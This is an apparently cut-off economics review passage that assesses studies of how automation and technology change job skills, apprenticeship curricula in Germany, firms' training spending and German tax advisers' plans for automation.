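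The list of skills alone could mean either a broader job or a deeper one. The rise in pay is better evidence of depth, because it suggests firms wanted people who were harder to find. This evidence isn't conclusive, since most adverts give no salary and a firm that is doing well may pay more for other reasons. On average, employers asked for only three or four more weeks of experience, and no more education. If these jobs did become deeper, the extra skill was probably the kind people learn at work.

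American adverts for jobs that do not need a degree fell by about 8 per cent, and those for routine manual jobs by about 11 per cent. The remaining adverts for these jobs asked for more skills and offered higher pay, but to fewer people. As in the Danish study, firms cut their recruitment for manual work. The shift towards soft skills was much smaller than in Denmark, with social and other soft skills together rising by only about 0.6 percentage points as a share of all skills.

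In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) also found longer skill lists, but their method makes the result hard to interpret. They analysed 14 million job adverts that Chinese listed companies and their subsidiaries posted from 2018 to 2022. They measured each company's AI capability by its stock of AI patent applications, so the results describe firms that invent AI, which may not be the firms that use it most. An increase of one standard deviation in that stock, or about 150 patents, went with about 3 per cent more listed skills, with similar increases for skills that are standard in the occupation and skills that are not. For the standard skills, the published standard errors imply a confidence interval of roughly 0 to 6 per cent.

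Chen and colleagues added up the skills in all the adverts that a company placed for an occupation in a year. A company that advertised 103 identical jobs instead of 100 would therefore appear to want 3 per cent more skills. They controlled for the company's size and the length of its adverts, but not for the number of adverts, so AI companies may appear to want more skills only because they were recruiting more people.

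To test whether AI was the cause, Chen and colleagues used differences in how often patent examiners approve applications. A company that happens to get lenient examiners has more patents approved, for reasons unrelated to how it recruits. This approach gave similar estimates, but it is poorly suited to a measure that counts applications whether or not an examiner approves them.

Even if the lists did get longer, the jobs may not have changed. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the increase to clearer adverts, because companies with more AI patents used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with" and described the same job more consistently. These companies also listed more skills that O\*NET added to an occupation only in 2022. This suggests more strongly that the work itself changed, since official tasks changed between 2018 and 2022 in 46 per cent of the occupations they could match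 in O\*NET. But new tasks can make a job either broader or deeper, so the Chinese results do not clearly support either kind of specialisation.

Portuguese evidence counts against the idea that automating firms mainly add experts. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, compared 14,720 firms that imported automation equipment between 2004 and 2021 with firms that did so later. The equipment included robots and computer-controlled machine tools, as well as data-processing machines and networked sensors. Hours worked rose most among people with little education, blue-collar workers and people in routine manual jobs. They did not rise significantly among highly educated workers, managers or professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

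The effect on total hours depended on firm size. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, hours rose by about 15 per cent (13 to 17 per cent). In larger firms, they fell by about 17 per cent (15 to 20 per cent), and STEM professionals lost the most. Because large firms employ most of the workers, total hours across all automating firms fell.

This pattern would fit Autor and Thompson's account of inventory clerks, whose job became easier to enter. But Tiedtke measured who worked at each firm, not what they did. A small firm that wins more orders after buying a machine may simply need more people to load it and pack the products. An operator who has learned to program the machine still counts as a blue-collar worker, so some of these jobs could have come to require more skill without changing the figures.

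Tiedtke's study can therefore be compared with the Danish results only on employment. Automating firms in Denmark employed fewer production workers, while in Portugal small automating firms employed more blue-collar workers and large ones employed fewer. The Danish estimates combine firms of all sizes, so small and large firms there could have differed too. Tiedtke also identified automation differently, by relying on imports. When Hellsten and colleagues did the same, they no longer found that Danish firms wanted more soft skills from their managers.

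## German machinists and the rewriting of apprenticeship curricula

German apprenticeship curricula show what workers have learned better than job adverts do, because they apply nationally and have the force of law. When a curriculum changes, researchers know which workers learned the new skills and which qualified too early to be taught them. *The Shelf Life of Incumbent Workers during Accelerating Technological Change* (Janssen and Mohrenweiser, 2018) examines one such change, in metal machining. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) examines hundreds of curriculum changes.

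### How firms and the state share the training

About 70 per cent of German workers have vocational training, most of them through apprenticeships. An apprentice usually spends three or four days a week at a firm and one or two at a vocational school, for about three years. The firm pays for the training at work and the federal states pay for the school, according to *Training regulations and how they are developed* (2025), a guide from the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB). Apprentices also contribute by accepting lower wages, which in manufacturing are less than half of a newly qualified worker's pay.

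Firms can choose whether to take apprentices, but those that do must teach the national curriculum, not just the skills they need. An outside board of employers, employees and teachers runs the final exams. On Becker's reasoning, firms should be reluctant to pay for such general skills. Salomons and colleagues suggest that binding curricula may instead encourage firms to invest in new skills, because every firm that trains apprentices must do so. But firms that train nobody can still hire apprentices who graduated from other firms.

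Employers, unions or the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) can propose revising an apprenticeship curriculum. Employers and unions first have to agree that the occupation needs a revision and settle the outline, such as the length of training. Experts from firms then write the new curriculum with federal ministries and school representatives. Employers and unions each name half of these experts, according to BIBB. Everyone involved has to agree to the result. After the official start, drafting takes about a year and the legal steps another six months.

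The talks before the official start can take longer. Most last a few months, but some take several years, according to the German employers' federation BDA in *Mehr Effizienz und Agilität bei der Ordnung von Berufen* (2025).

### Computer-controlled machines

Machinists make precision metal parts such as cogs and screws. Until the mid-1980s they worked on manual machines, and each apprentice specialised in drilling, turning or milling. Computer numerical control (CNC) then combined these processes in one machine that follows a program. Machinists now had to write programs, correct them and set up the tools, and even a small mistake in the code could damage the machine.

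In 1987 a new curriculum merged several machining occupations into one. Apprentices had to spend at least eight weeks on CNC programming and 26 weeks on non-manual machines, and make a part on a CNC machine in their final exam. Training grew from three years to three and a half. The trade became broader, because each apprentice now learned several machining processes, and deeper, because it also required programming.

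Many firms did not have the instructors or spare machines for this. The government subsidised the change, and firms sent apprentices to specialised training centres or to larger firms that had their own. Firms could keep the old curriculum during a transition period, and 55 per cent of the apprentices who started in 1987 followed it, but only 5 per cent of those who started in 1989 did. Some small firms seem to have temporarily stopped training.

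The training may also have changed how firms used the machines. Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite a 1990s survey in which 66 per cent of German firms programmed their CNC machines themselves, compared with about 8 per cent of French or British firms, which mostly paid outside specialists.

### The machinists who qualified too early

The first apprentices with compulsory CNC training qualified in 1991. Janssen and Mohrenweiser studied how their arrival affected machinists who had qualified between 1984 and 1989, most of whom were still in their twenties. They followed 9,075 of these machinists in social security records until 2010 and compared them with 10,846 metal mechanics, who assemble parts and do not use CNC machines. The mechanics had trained in the same firms and qualified in the same years, so both groups had faced similar recruiters, unions and economic conditions.

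Before 1991 the machinists and mechanics earned almost the same. Afterwards the machinists' pay grew more slowly, and the resulting gap never closed. In 2010 prices, the machinists' typical pay rose from about €71 a day before 1991 to €87 after it, while the mechanics' rose from €72 to €89.

| Outcome for the earlier machinists | Change relative to mechanics |
|---|---|
| Daily pay | −3.7% |
| Still in the occupation they trained for | −10 points |
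| Qualified as master craftsman or technician | −4.6 points |
| Still in the metal industry | −3.7 points |
| In a low-wage service job | +2 points |
| Unemployed at some time in the year | Up to +2 points, only in the first years |

German workers usually need a master craftsman's or technician's certificate to become a foreman, so the certificate is a reasonable measure of promotion. Only about 16 per cent of these machinists ever earned one, so a fall of nearly 5 percentage points is large.

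Even among machinists who stayed at the firm where they had trained, the share still working in the trade fell by nearly 8 percentage points. German law makes it hard to dismiss or demote people, so firms may have moved them to jobs with worse prospects instead.

The lost earnings added up to about 70 per cent of one year's pay, after discounting later losses at 5 per cent a year. American workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs lose far more, between 1.7 and 2.5 years' pay according to an estimate that Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite. The machinists mainly suffered from skill obsolescence, the fall in value of skills learned for an older technology. They lost pay and promotions but were seldom out of work.

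Better software had made CNC programming much simpler by the early 2000s, but the pay gap remained. The gap should have narrowed if the machinists' only problem had been that they could not program. Missing a promotion or leaving the trade in the early 1990s probably lowered their later pay in ways that easier programming could not reverse.

These workers had most of their careers ahead of them in which to benefit from learning to use CNC machines, but Janssen and Mohrenweiser suggest that the training cost too much in lost wages, that young workers could not easily borrow for it, and that firms found it cheaper to hire new graduates. This is only an interpretation, because the records do not show who retrained, but it fits the pattern of losses. Machinists who had qualified in 1984 lost about 6 per cent of their pay, while those who had qualified in 1988 or 1989 lost about 2 per cent. Some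 of the later group had probably already learned CNC at work or through a government scholarship.

CNC machines and newly trained machinists arrived at about the same time, and either could have held back older machinists' pay. Janssen and Mohrenweiser emphasise competition from the new graduates. They show that machinists who trained after the reform earned as much as mechanics, so the trade as a whole was not in decline. But CNC machines would presumably have made purely manual skills less valuable even if the curriculum had not changed. The study is therefore better evidence that the old skills lost value than that the new graduates caused the loss.

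The size of the loss is also less certain than a sample of thousands of workers suggests, because the study covers only two occupations. Anything else that held back machinists after 1991 would look like an effect of the reform. When Janssen and Mohrenweiser allowed the two trades to follow different long-term trends, the estimated loss fell to 1.4 per cent. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because the losses built up gradually. When they compared machinists with mechanics from firms that trained no machinists, the estimated loss was 4 per cent.

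### Five decades of curricula

Salomons and colleagues collected 756 curricula for 492 training occupations, covering 1971 to 2021, to find out whether new technology generally leads to new curricula. They measured each curriculum's exposure to digital technology by comparing its text with American patents from 20 to 25 years earlier. They used only breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. They matched the texts by meaning, much as Autor and Thompson did with task descriptions. A curriculum's exposure depends on how many patents closely match it. The best match for travel agents, for example, was a patent for a computer travel planning system.

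In an average year, 3.8 per cent of curricula changed. One standard deviation more exposure, equivalent to roughly 13 times as many matching patents, raised the chance of a change by 1.24 percentage points, or about a third. Among curricula that changed at some point, about 70 per cent of the less exposed ones were still unchanged after 15 years, compared with 40 per cent of the more exposed ones.

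Changes in German training are unlikely to have led to the inventions, because new patents had almost no effect on curricula for the first 15 years and a clear effect only after about 20. The link between patents and curriculum changes could also arise because employers and unions in trades close to digital technology, such as electronics, are better organised to revise curricula. Salomons and colleagues found a similar result when they compared occupations only within the same broad group and year, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

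### New skills or fewer old ones

The 1992 curriculum for process control electronics technicians explained how to join parts with screws, nuts and washers. Its 2003 successor required apprentices to install IT systems, advise customers and solve problems in a team. In many curricula, digital and social skills became more prominent, especially in the more exposed occupations, and routine tasks became less prominent. Changes within curricula account for about two-thirds of the fall in the routine content of apprenticeships between 1976 and 2021, and changes in which occupations apprentices trained for account for the rest.

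Salomons and colleagues conclude that curricula changed mainly by adding new skills. The average update removed almost 200 different words and added only about 170, but their conclusion is based on how those words changed the character of the training, not on how many there were. However routine a curriculum was to begin with, the added words were less routine than the text that stayed. Removing words had mixed effects, since the most routine curricula lost routine content while the least routine ones lost some non-routine content. Words are only a rough guide to skills, since a new curriculum can describe an old skill in new terms, but the results were similar when the researchers ignored close synonyms.

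Updates to the curricula added material as well as removing routine tasks, which suggests that training became deeper. With removals alone, apprentices would have learned less than their predecessors, and their occupations would have become narrower. The updated curricula also used more words that a typical 14-year-old would not know, which Autor and Thompson treat as a sign of expertise.

There is little sign that occupations became narrower. About a quarter of updates merged occupations, as the machinists' reform did, and only 8 per cent split one into several. But a merged occupation can still offer separate specialisms, so each apprentice's training may not have become broader.

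### Entrants gained and older workers lost

Salomons and colleagues then studied how 365 curriculum updates affected pay. For each update, they compared people who started training in the five years before it with people who started in the years after. They then compared this difference with the difference over the same years in occupations whose curricula did not change. The results for new entrants cover their first five years after qualifying, and those for existing workers show the effect five years after the update.

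| Group | Effect on daily pay |
|---|---|
| New entrants, all updates | Up to +3.3% |
| New entrants, technology-intensive updates | Up to +5.5% |
| Existing workers aged 24–34 | No clear change |
| Existing workers aged 35–44 | −2.2% |
| Existing workers aged 45–54 | −3.3% |
| Existing workers aged 55–65 | −9.7% |

The paper's headline figure is 5.5 per cent, but its detailed estimates for technology-intensive updates peak at 5.2 per cent, compared with about 2.2 per cent for other updates. Entrants with the new training were also up to 2.9 percentage points less likely to leave their occupation, from a base of 34 per cent.

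About two-thirds of the entrants' gain disappears when people at the same firm are compared, so most of it came from getting jobs at firms that pay better. The graduates do benefit, but if the firm would otherwise have hired someone else, part of the gain came at that person's expense.

Better recruits do not seem to explain the gain. The schooling, age and sex of apprentices did not change around the updates, and neither did the pay level of the firms that trained them. Rising demand is harder to rule out. Employers and unions revise a curriculum when they think firms need new skills, and that need could raise pay by itself. The entrants' gain remained after Salomons and colleagues controlled for the old curriculum's exposure to technology, but they measured exposure with patents, which capture only part of what employers want. The gain appeared only with the third group of apprentices to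 follow a new curriculum. Firms and schools may have needed time to teach it well, or demand may have been rising gradually over the same years.

The same adjustment for technology reduced the oldest workers' loss from 9.7 to 7.5 per cent, although with a smaller sample. The records show daily pay but not hours, so part of the loss could come from moves to part-time work. Five years after an update, this group was aged 60 to 70, and the estimate covers only those still working.

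In euros, an older worker lost more than an entrant gained. A loss of 9.7 per cent is about €11 a day for someone on the existing workers' average pay of €113, while an entrant on the average of €70 gained about €2.30 a day. Entrants have decades to benefit, but the study follows their pay for only five years.

Existing workers under 35 lost nothing on average, although they changed occupation more often. The machinists were under 35 in 1991 and still lost out. Their trade had changed unusually sharply, from manual skill to programming, whereas after a typical update young workers may be close enough in skill to the newcomers to catch up.

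Firms also invested more when their apprentices started on a new curriculum. They spent about 7 per cent more on capital than similar firms in the first year and 13 per cent more in the second, and the increase came mostly after technology-intensive updates. Salomons and colleagues take this as evidence that skills and equipment are complements. But these apprentices had not yet qualified, so some of the money probably went on equipment to train them. The two groups also differed, since 42 per cent of the firms with new curricula were manufacturers, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

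### Keeping up with AI

The advance in AI since 2023 has taken about as long as one apprenticeship. If German employers and unions had applied to revise the curriculum in December 2026, the new version could have taken effect in August 2028, and its first apprentices would qualify in 2031. If higher pay again appeared only with the third group of apprentices, it would start in 2033.

Most occupations go much longer without a revision. BIBB counts 123 modernised curricula between 2011 and 2022, out of about 327 recognised occupations. At that rate, revising every curriculum once would take over 30 years. Salomons and colleagues report a shorter average gap of 15.3 years because they include only curricula that did change.

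The machinists' reform was also slow, but CNC machines spread slowly enough that the new graduates arrived while firms were still adopting them. According to Janssen and Mohrenweiser, the machines date from the 1970s and became standard in Germany only between the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI leaves less time to revise curricula because a firm can start using a new model without replacing its machinery.

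The employers' federation BDA wants the formal procedure for revising curricula to take no more than 12 months, with a simpler process for small changes. But it argues that a new technology such as AI should never be the only reason for a revision. In its view, curricula should set minimum standards without naming particular technologies, and each firm should adapt them to its own work. Firms can teach more than the minimum, and Janssen and Mohrenweiser cite a study in which about half of the firms that trained metalworkers taught extra skills, such as English.

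With general wording, a firm could teach the latest AI tools without waiting for a new curriculum, but another could leave them out. The 1987 reform, by contrast, specified eight weeks of programming and a practical exam on a CNC machine, so firms without suitable machines had to find them elsewhere. Employers have an interest in rules that cost them less, and specific rules are especially expensive for small firms.

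Faster revisions would still not help people who have already qualified, because a new curriculum applies only to new apprentices. Faster revisions would also make each group's training go out of date sooner. A machinist who qualified in the summer of 1989 was competing with better-trained newcomers by early 1991.

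## Whether firms that adopt new technology train their staff more

Workers who qualified before a curriculum changed depend mostly on their employers for retraining. A firm that buys new equipment has a reason to train them, because someone has to run it. But the firm can also hire people who already know how, or choose equipment that takes less skill to use. A study of American valve factories found that those adopting new technology also introduced new training, while a study of firms across Europe and the United States found that spending on training fell.

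### American valve factories

Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, visited five American valve factories and surveyed 212, about half of all American valve factories with more than 20 employees. Factories sell some valves from a catalogue, such as those in air conditioners, and make others to order for a chemical plant or a submarine. The survey asked managers to compare 2002 with 1997. By 2002 nearly 90 per cent of the factories had CNC machines, the technology that German machinists had to learn, and 74 per cent had bought a new one in the previous five years.

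The newer machines can cut a valve from more angles without an operator repositioning it, so one machine can replace several. At one factory, a typical product needed seven machines in 1980 and two in 2002. The newer machines also take less time to set up. Before each production run, an operator has to program the machine, fit the cutting tools, make a test piece and correct any errors. In one factory's records, set-up typically took more than eight hours, while the run took about 46 minutes. Set-up was 56 minutes shorter when that factory used one fewer machine to make a product. Across the survey, the median set-up time for a factory's main product fell from three hours to one and a half, and it fell most where factories had upgraded their machines.

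Quicker set-up matters most for small orders. If an hour of set-up costs $60 for the operator and the machine, a three-hour set-up adds $1.80 to the cost of each valve in a batch of 100, but $18 to each valve in a batch of ten. Halving the set-up time saves 90 cents per valve on the large order and $9 on the small one, which makes custom work more attractive. Factories that bought new machines were more likely to report a shift towards custom orders. They may also have been more likely to report a shift towards catalogue orders, although that estimate could be due to chance. The evidence that the machines changed what factories sold is therefore weaker than the evidence that they saved time.

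In theory, the new machines could have raised or lowered the need for skill. Set-up is the most skilled part of the work, so a factory that makes the same products with shorter set-ups needs less skill. But a factory that takes on more custom orders has to set up its machines more often. The survey suggests that the need for skill rose.

| Change from 1997 to 2002 | Share of factories | Difference if the factory bought a new CNC machine |
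|---|---|---|
| **Skill became more important for operators** | | |
| Programming | 53% | +28 points |
| Engineering knowledge | 52% | +19 points |
| Computer skills | 71% | +14 points |
| Problem-solving | 68% | +14 points |
| **Factory introduced a practice it had lacked** | | |
| Technical training | 36% | +26 points |
| Teams | 42% | +31 points |

The estimates for computer skills and problem-solving are only marginally significant. Still, the operators' jobs seem to have become deeper. The survey did not measure how many tasks they had, so it does not show whether the jobs also became broader or narrower.

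Factories that bought new machines employed, on average, one more CNC operator and 14 fewer other production workers. Some production workers may have retrained as operators while others left, but Bartel and colleagues did not follow individual workers.

Training also seems to have improved productivity. Set-up times fell by roughly 40 per cent in factories that introduced technical training, relative to other factories with similar changes in machinery. If training and the new machines were complements, training should have had a larger effect in factories that had upgraded their machines, but no larger effect was detectable. The survey recorded only whether a factory had a training programme, not how many people attended or what it cost. And, as in the Danish study, a change of management could explain both the machines and the training.

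### Testing whether technology and training are substitutes

*Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training* (Brunello, Rückert and colleagues, 2023) uses data on what firms spent on training. The data come from the European Investment Bank's annual survey for 2018 to 2020 and cover 7,899 firms in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each firm reported whether it used four technologies relevant to its sector. For manufacturers, these were robots, 3D printing, connected devices, and big data or AI. The list for builders included drones, and the list for service firms included online platforms. A firm counted as an adopter if it used at least one of the four.

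In 2020, firms that adopted new technology spent an average of €240 per employee on training, while other firms spent €190. Adopters were also larger, paid higher wages and more often had formal systems for monitoring performance, so they may have trained more even without the technology. Brunello and colleagues therefore looked at how spending changed from one year to the next. They report that training spending per employee fell by 1.3 to 1.7 per cent among adopters, relative to similar firms.

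The true fall was probably larger. The study measures changes in ln(1 + *t*), where *t* is spending per employee, apparently in thousands of euros. For a firm that spends €240 per employee, *t* is 0.24, and a fall of 0.017 in the logarithm is about €21, or 9 per cent of its spending. By the same calculation, the lower estimate is about 7 per cent. These falls are closer to the results in the published version, Brunello, Rückert and colleagues (2026), which has the same title but compares adopters with non-adopters using difference-in-differences. In that version, spending per employee hardly changed at first, but was 11.3 per cent lower after two years and 13.8 per cent lower after three.

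To explain the fall, the 2023 version estimates a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its inputs. Leaving out the control variables, it is

y = αe + δk + β_T T + β_G G + β_GT (G × T)

where y, e and k are the logarithms of value added, employment and capital. T is the firm's stock of training per employee in thousands of euros, which is what it has spent over the years minus 17 per cent a year for skills that fade or leave with departing workers. G is 1 if the firm uses the technology and 0 if it does not.

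The last term is the interaction between technology and training. The two are complements if its coefficient, β_GT, is positive, and substitutes if it is clearly negative. The estimates are 0.032 for β_T, 0.053 for β_G and −0.019 for β_GT. An extra €1,000 of training per employee therefore raises output by about 3.2 per cent in a firm without the technology, but by only 1.3 per cent in a firm that has it.

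A firm that gets less from each training course has a reason to buy fewer courses. The result does not show why training became less productive. The technology may have left workers with simpler tasks, or with tasks they learn informally from colleagues.

The estimate of β_GT is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.037 to −0.001. Well-run firms may adopt more technology, train their staff more and produce more, which would distort all three estimates. Brunello and colleagues tried to correct for this by using each firm's spending on materials as a proxy for its productivity, but they lacked that figure for about 55 per cent of firms and predicted it from sales.

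### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Suppose a factory spends €200 on training each of its 100 workers. It then buys new machines, spends €500 each on a programming course for 20 operators, and cuts spending on the other 80 to €100 each. Average spending falls from €200 to €180 per worker. The valve survey would correctly record a new training programme, and the European survey would correctly record a 10 per cent fall in spending.

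Training spending per worker can also fall while total spending rises, if the firm grows. Brunello and colleagues conclude from their model that cheaper technology increases employment by enough to raise a firm's total stock of training. Their direct estimates do not support this, because employment rose by at most about 0.6 per cent after adoption, and even that could be due to chance, while spending per worker fell by a larger percentage.

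Some of the fall may reflect cheaper courses. Firms with more digital technology can more easily move training online, especially in 2020, when the pandemic closed many classrooms. But fewer people also seem to have been training, according to the European labour force survey. Where firms in a country and sector used one more technology on average, the share of workers who had recently taken part in job-related training later fell by about 2.5 per cent.

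When Brunello and colleagues separated robots, drones and 3D printers from the other technologies, both groups appeared to be substitutes for training, and the difference between them was too small to distinguish from chance. One might have expected a larger difference, because platforms were the most common technology in services, and a hotel that joins a booking platform probably needs less training than a factory that buys a new CNC machine.

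Firms can also hire people who already have the skills they need. Antonioli and colleagues found that Italian manufacturers relied on outside recruitment for every type of innovation in the study. Internal training helped most with circular innovations, such as reusing materials. If firms elsewhere behave similarly, a shortage of digital skills could lead them to recruit more without training more. The valve factories may also have hired their new CNC operators from outside.

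Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that neither study measured. Larger valve factories and those with more competitors were more likely to buy new machines. In the European data, unmeasured differences between firms would have to matter about six times as much as the measured ones to account for the fall in training. This is reassuring only if the survey measured the most important differences, and it had little information on managers' plans.

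National policy may also explain the differences. Training fell after adoption in countries where employers can dismiss workers relatively easily, but hardly changed where dismissal is harder. It also fell where public spending on training is low, but rose where spending is high, including in Denmark. This fits the small rise in publicly funded courses that Hellsten and colleagues found there. But Denmark and Germany combine high spending with relatively easy dismissal, so training would be expected to rise under one explanation and fall under the other. The groups of countries also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that subsidies caused firms to train more.

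### German firms that reorganised

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2023), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, followed individual workers after their employers reorganised. They linked a survey of West German firms to social security records from 1975 to 2010. They measured reorganisation by counting how many of four changes a firm made in three years: delegating decisions, introducing teamwork, setting up profit centres, and merging or restructuring departments. These changes often accompany new computer systems, but a firm can merge two departments without automating anything, so the study is better evidence about reorganisation in general than about automation.

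Each change reduced the share of routine jobs in a firm by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average fall of 1.2 points over three years. Battisti and colleagues found that firms also offered more training and moved some routine workers into abstract jobs, which are mainly non-routine mental work. For example, a warehouse worker might become a technician. On average, routine workers in these firms did not clearly lose employment or earnings compared with similar workers elsewhere.

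The table shows how one organisational change affected where people who had held routine jobs were working later.

| Later situation | Effect after three years | Effect after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Routine job | −0.22 points | −0.49 points |
| Abstract job | +0.15 points | +0.18 points |
| Manual job | +0.04 points | +0.16 points |
| Not working | +0.03 points | +0.15 points |

After three years, most of the people who had left routine work because of the change were in abstract jobs, usually at the same firm. After six years, only about a third were. Nearly as many had moved to manual jobs, which paid about the same as routine ones. A similar number were not working, although this estimate is very imprecise. By then, most of the additional moves into abstract work were to other employers. Retraining within the firm may therefore have brought some promotions forward more than it created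 new ones.

All of these effects are small. About 2.9 per cent of routine workers moved to abstract jobs within three years, and one organisational change raised this to about 3.1 per cent. Pay grew by 3.7 per cent over three years for workers who moved, compared with 2.3 per cent for those who stayed in routine work.

Older workers fared worse. Among routine workers aged 55 to 59, each change reduced the share still working three years later by 1.3 percentage points, from about 42 per cent, and they were no more likely to move to abstract jobs. Older workers in abstract jobs and those with degrees also left work more often. Battisti and colleagues suggest that training brings smaller returns when a worker will soon retire. If so, firms and older workers both have less reason to invest in training, which could also help explain why older Germans lost the most pay when apprenticeship curricula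 changed.

Routine workers moved up more often in firms that already trained many apprentices and in firms that recognised a union. Firms that already have instructors and a workshop can presumably retrain adults more cheaply. German unions also offer subsidised courses. But firms that train many apprentices may also have more skilled jobs to fill.

These results seem more favourable than those for German machinists, whose pay fell behind for two decades, but the two studies made different comparisons. Battisti and colleagues compared workers whose firms reorganised with similar workers at other firms. If a skill loses value across a whole trade, both groups lose, so comparing them doesn't reveal the loss. The machinist study could detect such a loss because it compared one trade with another.

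### AI compared with robots and software

Few of the firms in these studies used AI. In Brunello and colleagues' data for 2020, 4 per cent of manufacturers and 11 per cent of infrastructure firms used AI or big data, and this was before language models became common at work.

*Automation and Human Capital Investment* (Rony, 2026) uses an international survey of adult skills to compare workers exposed to different technologies. Workers more exposed to robots or software received less training, while those more exposed to AI received more. The pattern was similar across age groups and skill levels. When Rony instead measured how easily machines could do a person's tasks, without distinguishing between technologies, workers whose tasks were easier to automate again received less training.

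This could mean that employers treated AI as a tool for their staff and older technologies as replacements for them. An employer that expects to automate a job has little reason to train the person doing it. But these are correlations with exposure, not adoption. People in jobs exposed to AI may work in fields such as finance or engineering, where employers pay for regular courses anyway. The similar pattern across skill levels makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. If employers now use AI to do whole tasks their staff used to do, its link with training could come to resemble that of robots and software.

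### Whether training protects workers from automation

Training would be worth more to workers if it moved them into tasks that machines cannot easily do. *Training, Automation, and Wages* (Falck, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that job training reduces a worker's automation risk by 4.7 percentage points, from an average of about 46 per cent. The published version, *Firm Training, Automation, and Wages* (2026), lowers the estimate to 3.8 points. For comparison, the 2024 version puts the risk at 40 per cent for computing professionals and 44 per cent for computing technicians.

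Both versions use the same skills survey as Rony, with over 90,000 workers in 37 countries. Falck and colleagues calculated each worker's risk from the tasks they reported doing, so workers in the same occupation can have different risks. They then compared workers who had received training in the past year with untrained workers in the same country, occupation and industry. They gave more weight to untrained workers who resembled the trained ones, so that the two groups matched on average in education, numeracy test scores, employer size and other characteristics.

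This comparison cannot show whether the training or the new tasks came first. For example, a bank might promote a clerk to team leader and send her on a management course. Her estimated automation risk would fall because she now plans other people's work, which the measure treats as hard to automate. The promotion changed her tasks, but the course would appear to have lowered her risk.

Follow-up data from Germany, where researchers interviewed the same people again three and a half years later, make it unlikely that the whole result comes from employers training people whose jobs were already safe. The estimate fell only slightly when Falck and colleagues accounted for each person's earlier risk, and training was also linked to lower risk when they compared the same people over time. These comparisons do not account for promotions between the two interviews.

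Other results could reflect either a real effect of training or promotions. Longer courses were associated with larger reductions in risk, and trained workers had better digital skills. The reduction was largest when employers paid at least part of the cost, which may be because they choose more useful courses or because they pay for people they already plan to promote. Training probably changes some workers' tasks, but 3.8 points likely overstates the effect.

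The measure of risk is also dated. It uses ratings from a 2017 article by Frey and Osborne and counts advising people and solving complex problems as hard to automate, but language models can now do much of both. Workers whose training led them to do more of these tasks may therefore be less protected from AI than from robots.

In the 2024 version, workers with training earned about 8 per cent more per hour than similar workers without it. Lower automation risk accounted for only about a fifth of that difference, and for 15 per cent of the difference in the published version. Training may therefore be a good investment for a worker even if it offers little protection from automation.

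### Who receives the training

Most employers provide little formal training. In Brunello and colleagues' data, 44.5 per cent of firms spent money on it in 2020. Firms spent an average of €240 per employee, less than a twentieth of what they invested in land, buildings and equipment. The average ranged from €20 in Bulgaria to €330 in Sweden. An hour of training cost about €63 in Europe in 2015, so €240 would buy less than four hours a year. Among firms that spent money on training, the average was €476.

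These averages do not show which workers attended training. Falck and colleagues cite two studies, by Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) and Heß and colleagues (2023), which found that the workers most exposed to automation were the least likely to take part.

It is harder to tell who is learning to use AI, because the skills survey records which workers had training but not what the courses taught. The investment bank's survey records what firms spend and does not count the workers they train.

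## German tax advisers' training plans and large companies' retraining programmes

Between November 2024 and April 2025, German tax advisers answered a survey about what new tasks automation was creating and whether they planned to train their staff for it. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) reports on an experiment in this survey, which tested whether employers change their plans when they learn how much of the work can already be automated.

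The survey of German tax advisers went to more than 80,000 email addresses from the official register. Removing retired advisers, professors and implausible answers left 1,736 respondents. The typical firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million. Respondents roughly matched the profession in age, sex and region. However, they came from only about 2 per cent of the addresses, and advisers interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

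### What the employers learned

Employers first estimated how much of the core work in four jobs a computer could do, and were then split at random into four equal groups. One group saw only their own answers again. The other three groups saw their answers next to estimates from the research institute of the German Federal Employment Agency, either for the two less skilled jobs, for the two more skilled jobs or for all four. The institute's estimate is the share of a job's core tasks that current technology could fully automate. It measures exposure and gives every task the same weight, however long the task takes.

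| Job | Automatable tasks (institute) | Rise in employers' estimates | Effect on expected growth in revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | +13.1 points | +7.3 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | +12.2 points | +5.8 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | +9.1 points | +3.6 points |
| Auditor | 57% | +9.3 points | +4.1 points |

The last two columns are for a typical change in belief among employers who saw all four estimates.

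Before seeing the institute's estimates, 99 per cent of employers gave a lower figure for tax clerks and 89 per cent gave a lower figure for auditors. The result for clerks is less striking because the institute's estimate was 100 per cent, so any other answer had to be lower.

A score of 100 per cent also does not mean that the job will soon disappear. Software could do most bookkeeping, payroll and VAT filing before language models existed, but firms still employed clerks. Employers said this was because clients want a person to talk to, and some still bring in a box of receipts at the end of the year for someone to sort.

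### Effects on hiring, pay and new tasks

| Outcome | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring over three years, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No clear change |
| Dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No clear change |
| Expected change in profit due to AI | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Planned change in hourly pay over 12 months | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
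| Plans to adopt AI tools | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Plans investment or training on automation | 76% | +5 points |

Employers were asked how many people they would dismiss, and how many they would move to new tasks, if automation could replace the work. The figure for dismissals therefore does not mean that they intended to dismiss nearly a quarter of their staff. Dismissals were rare in practice, since there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023.

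Brüll and colleagues also checked which firms advertised jobs between April and August 2025 and found no effect. But only 1.3 per cent of firms posted a vacancy, so the confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about 15 per cent to a rise of nearly 40 per cent.

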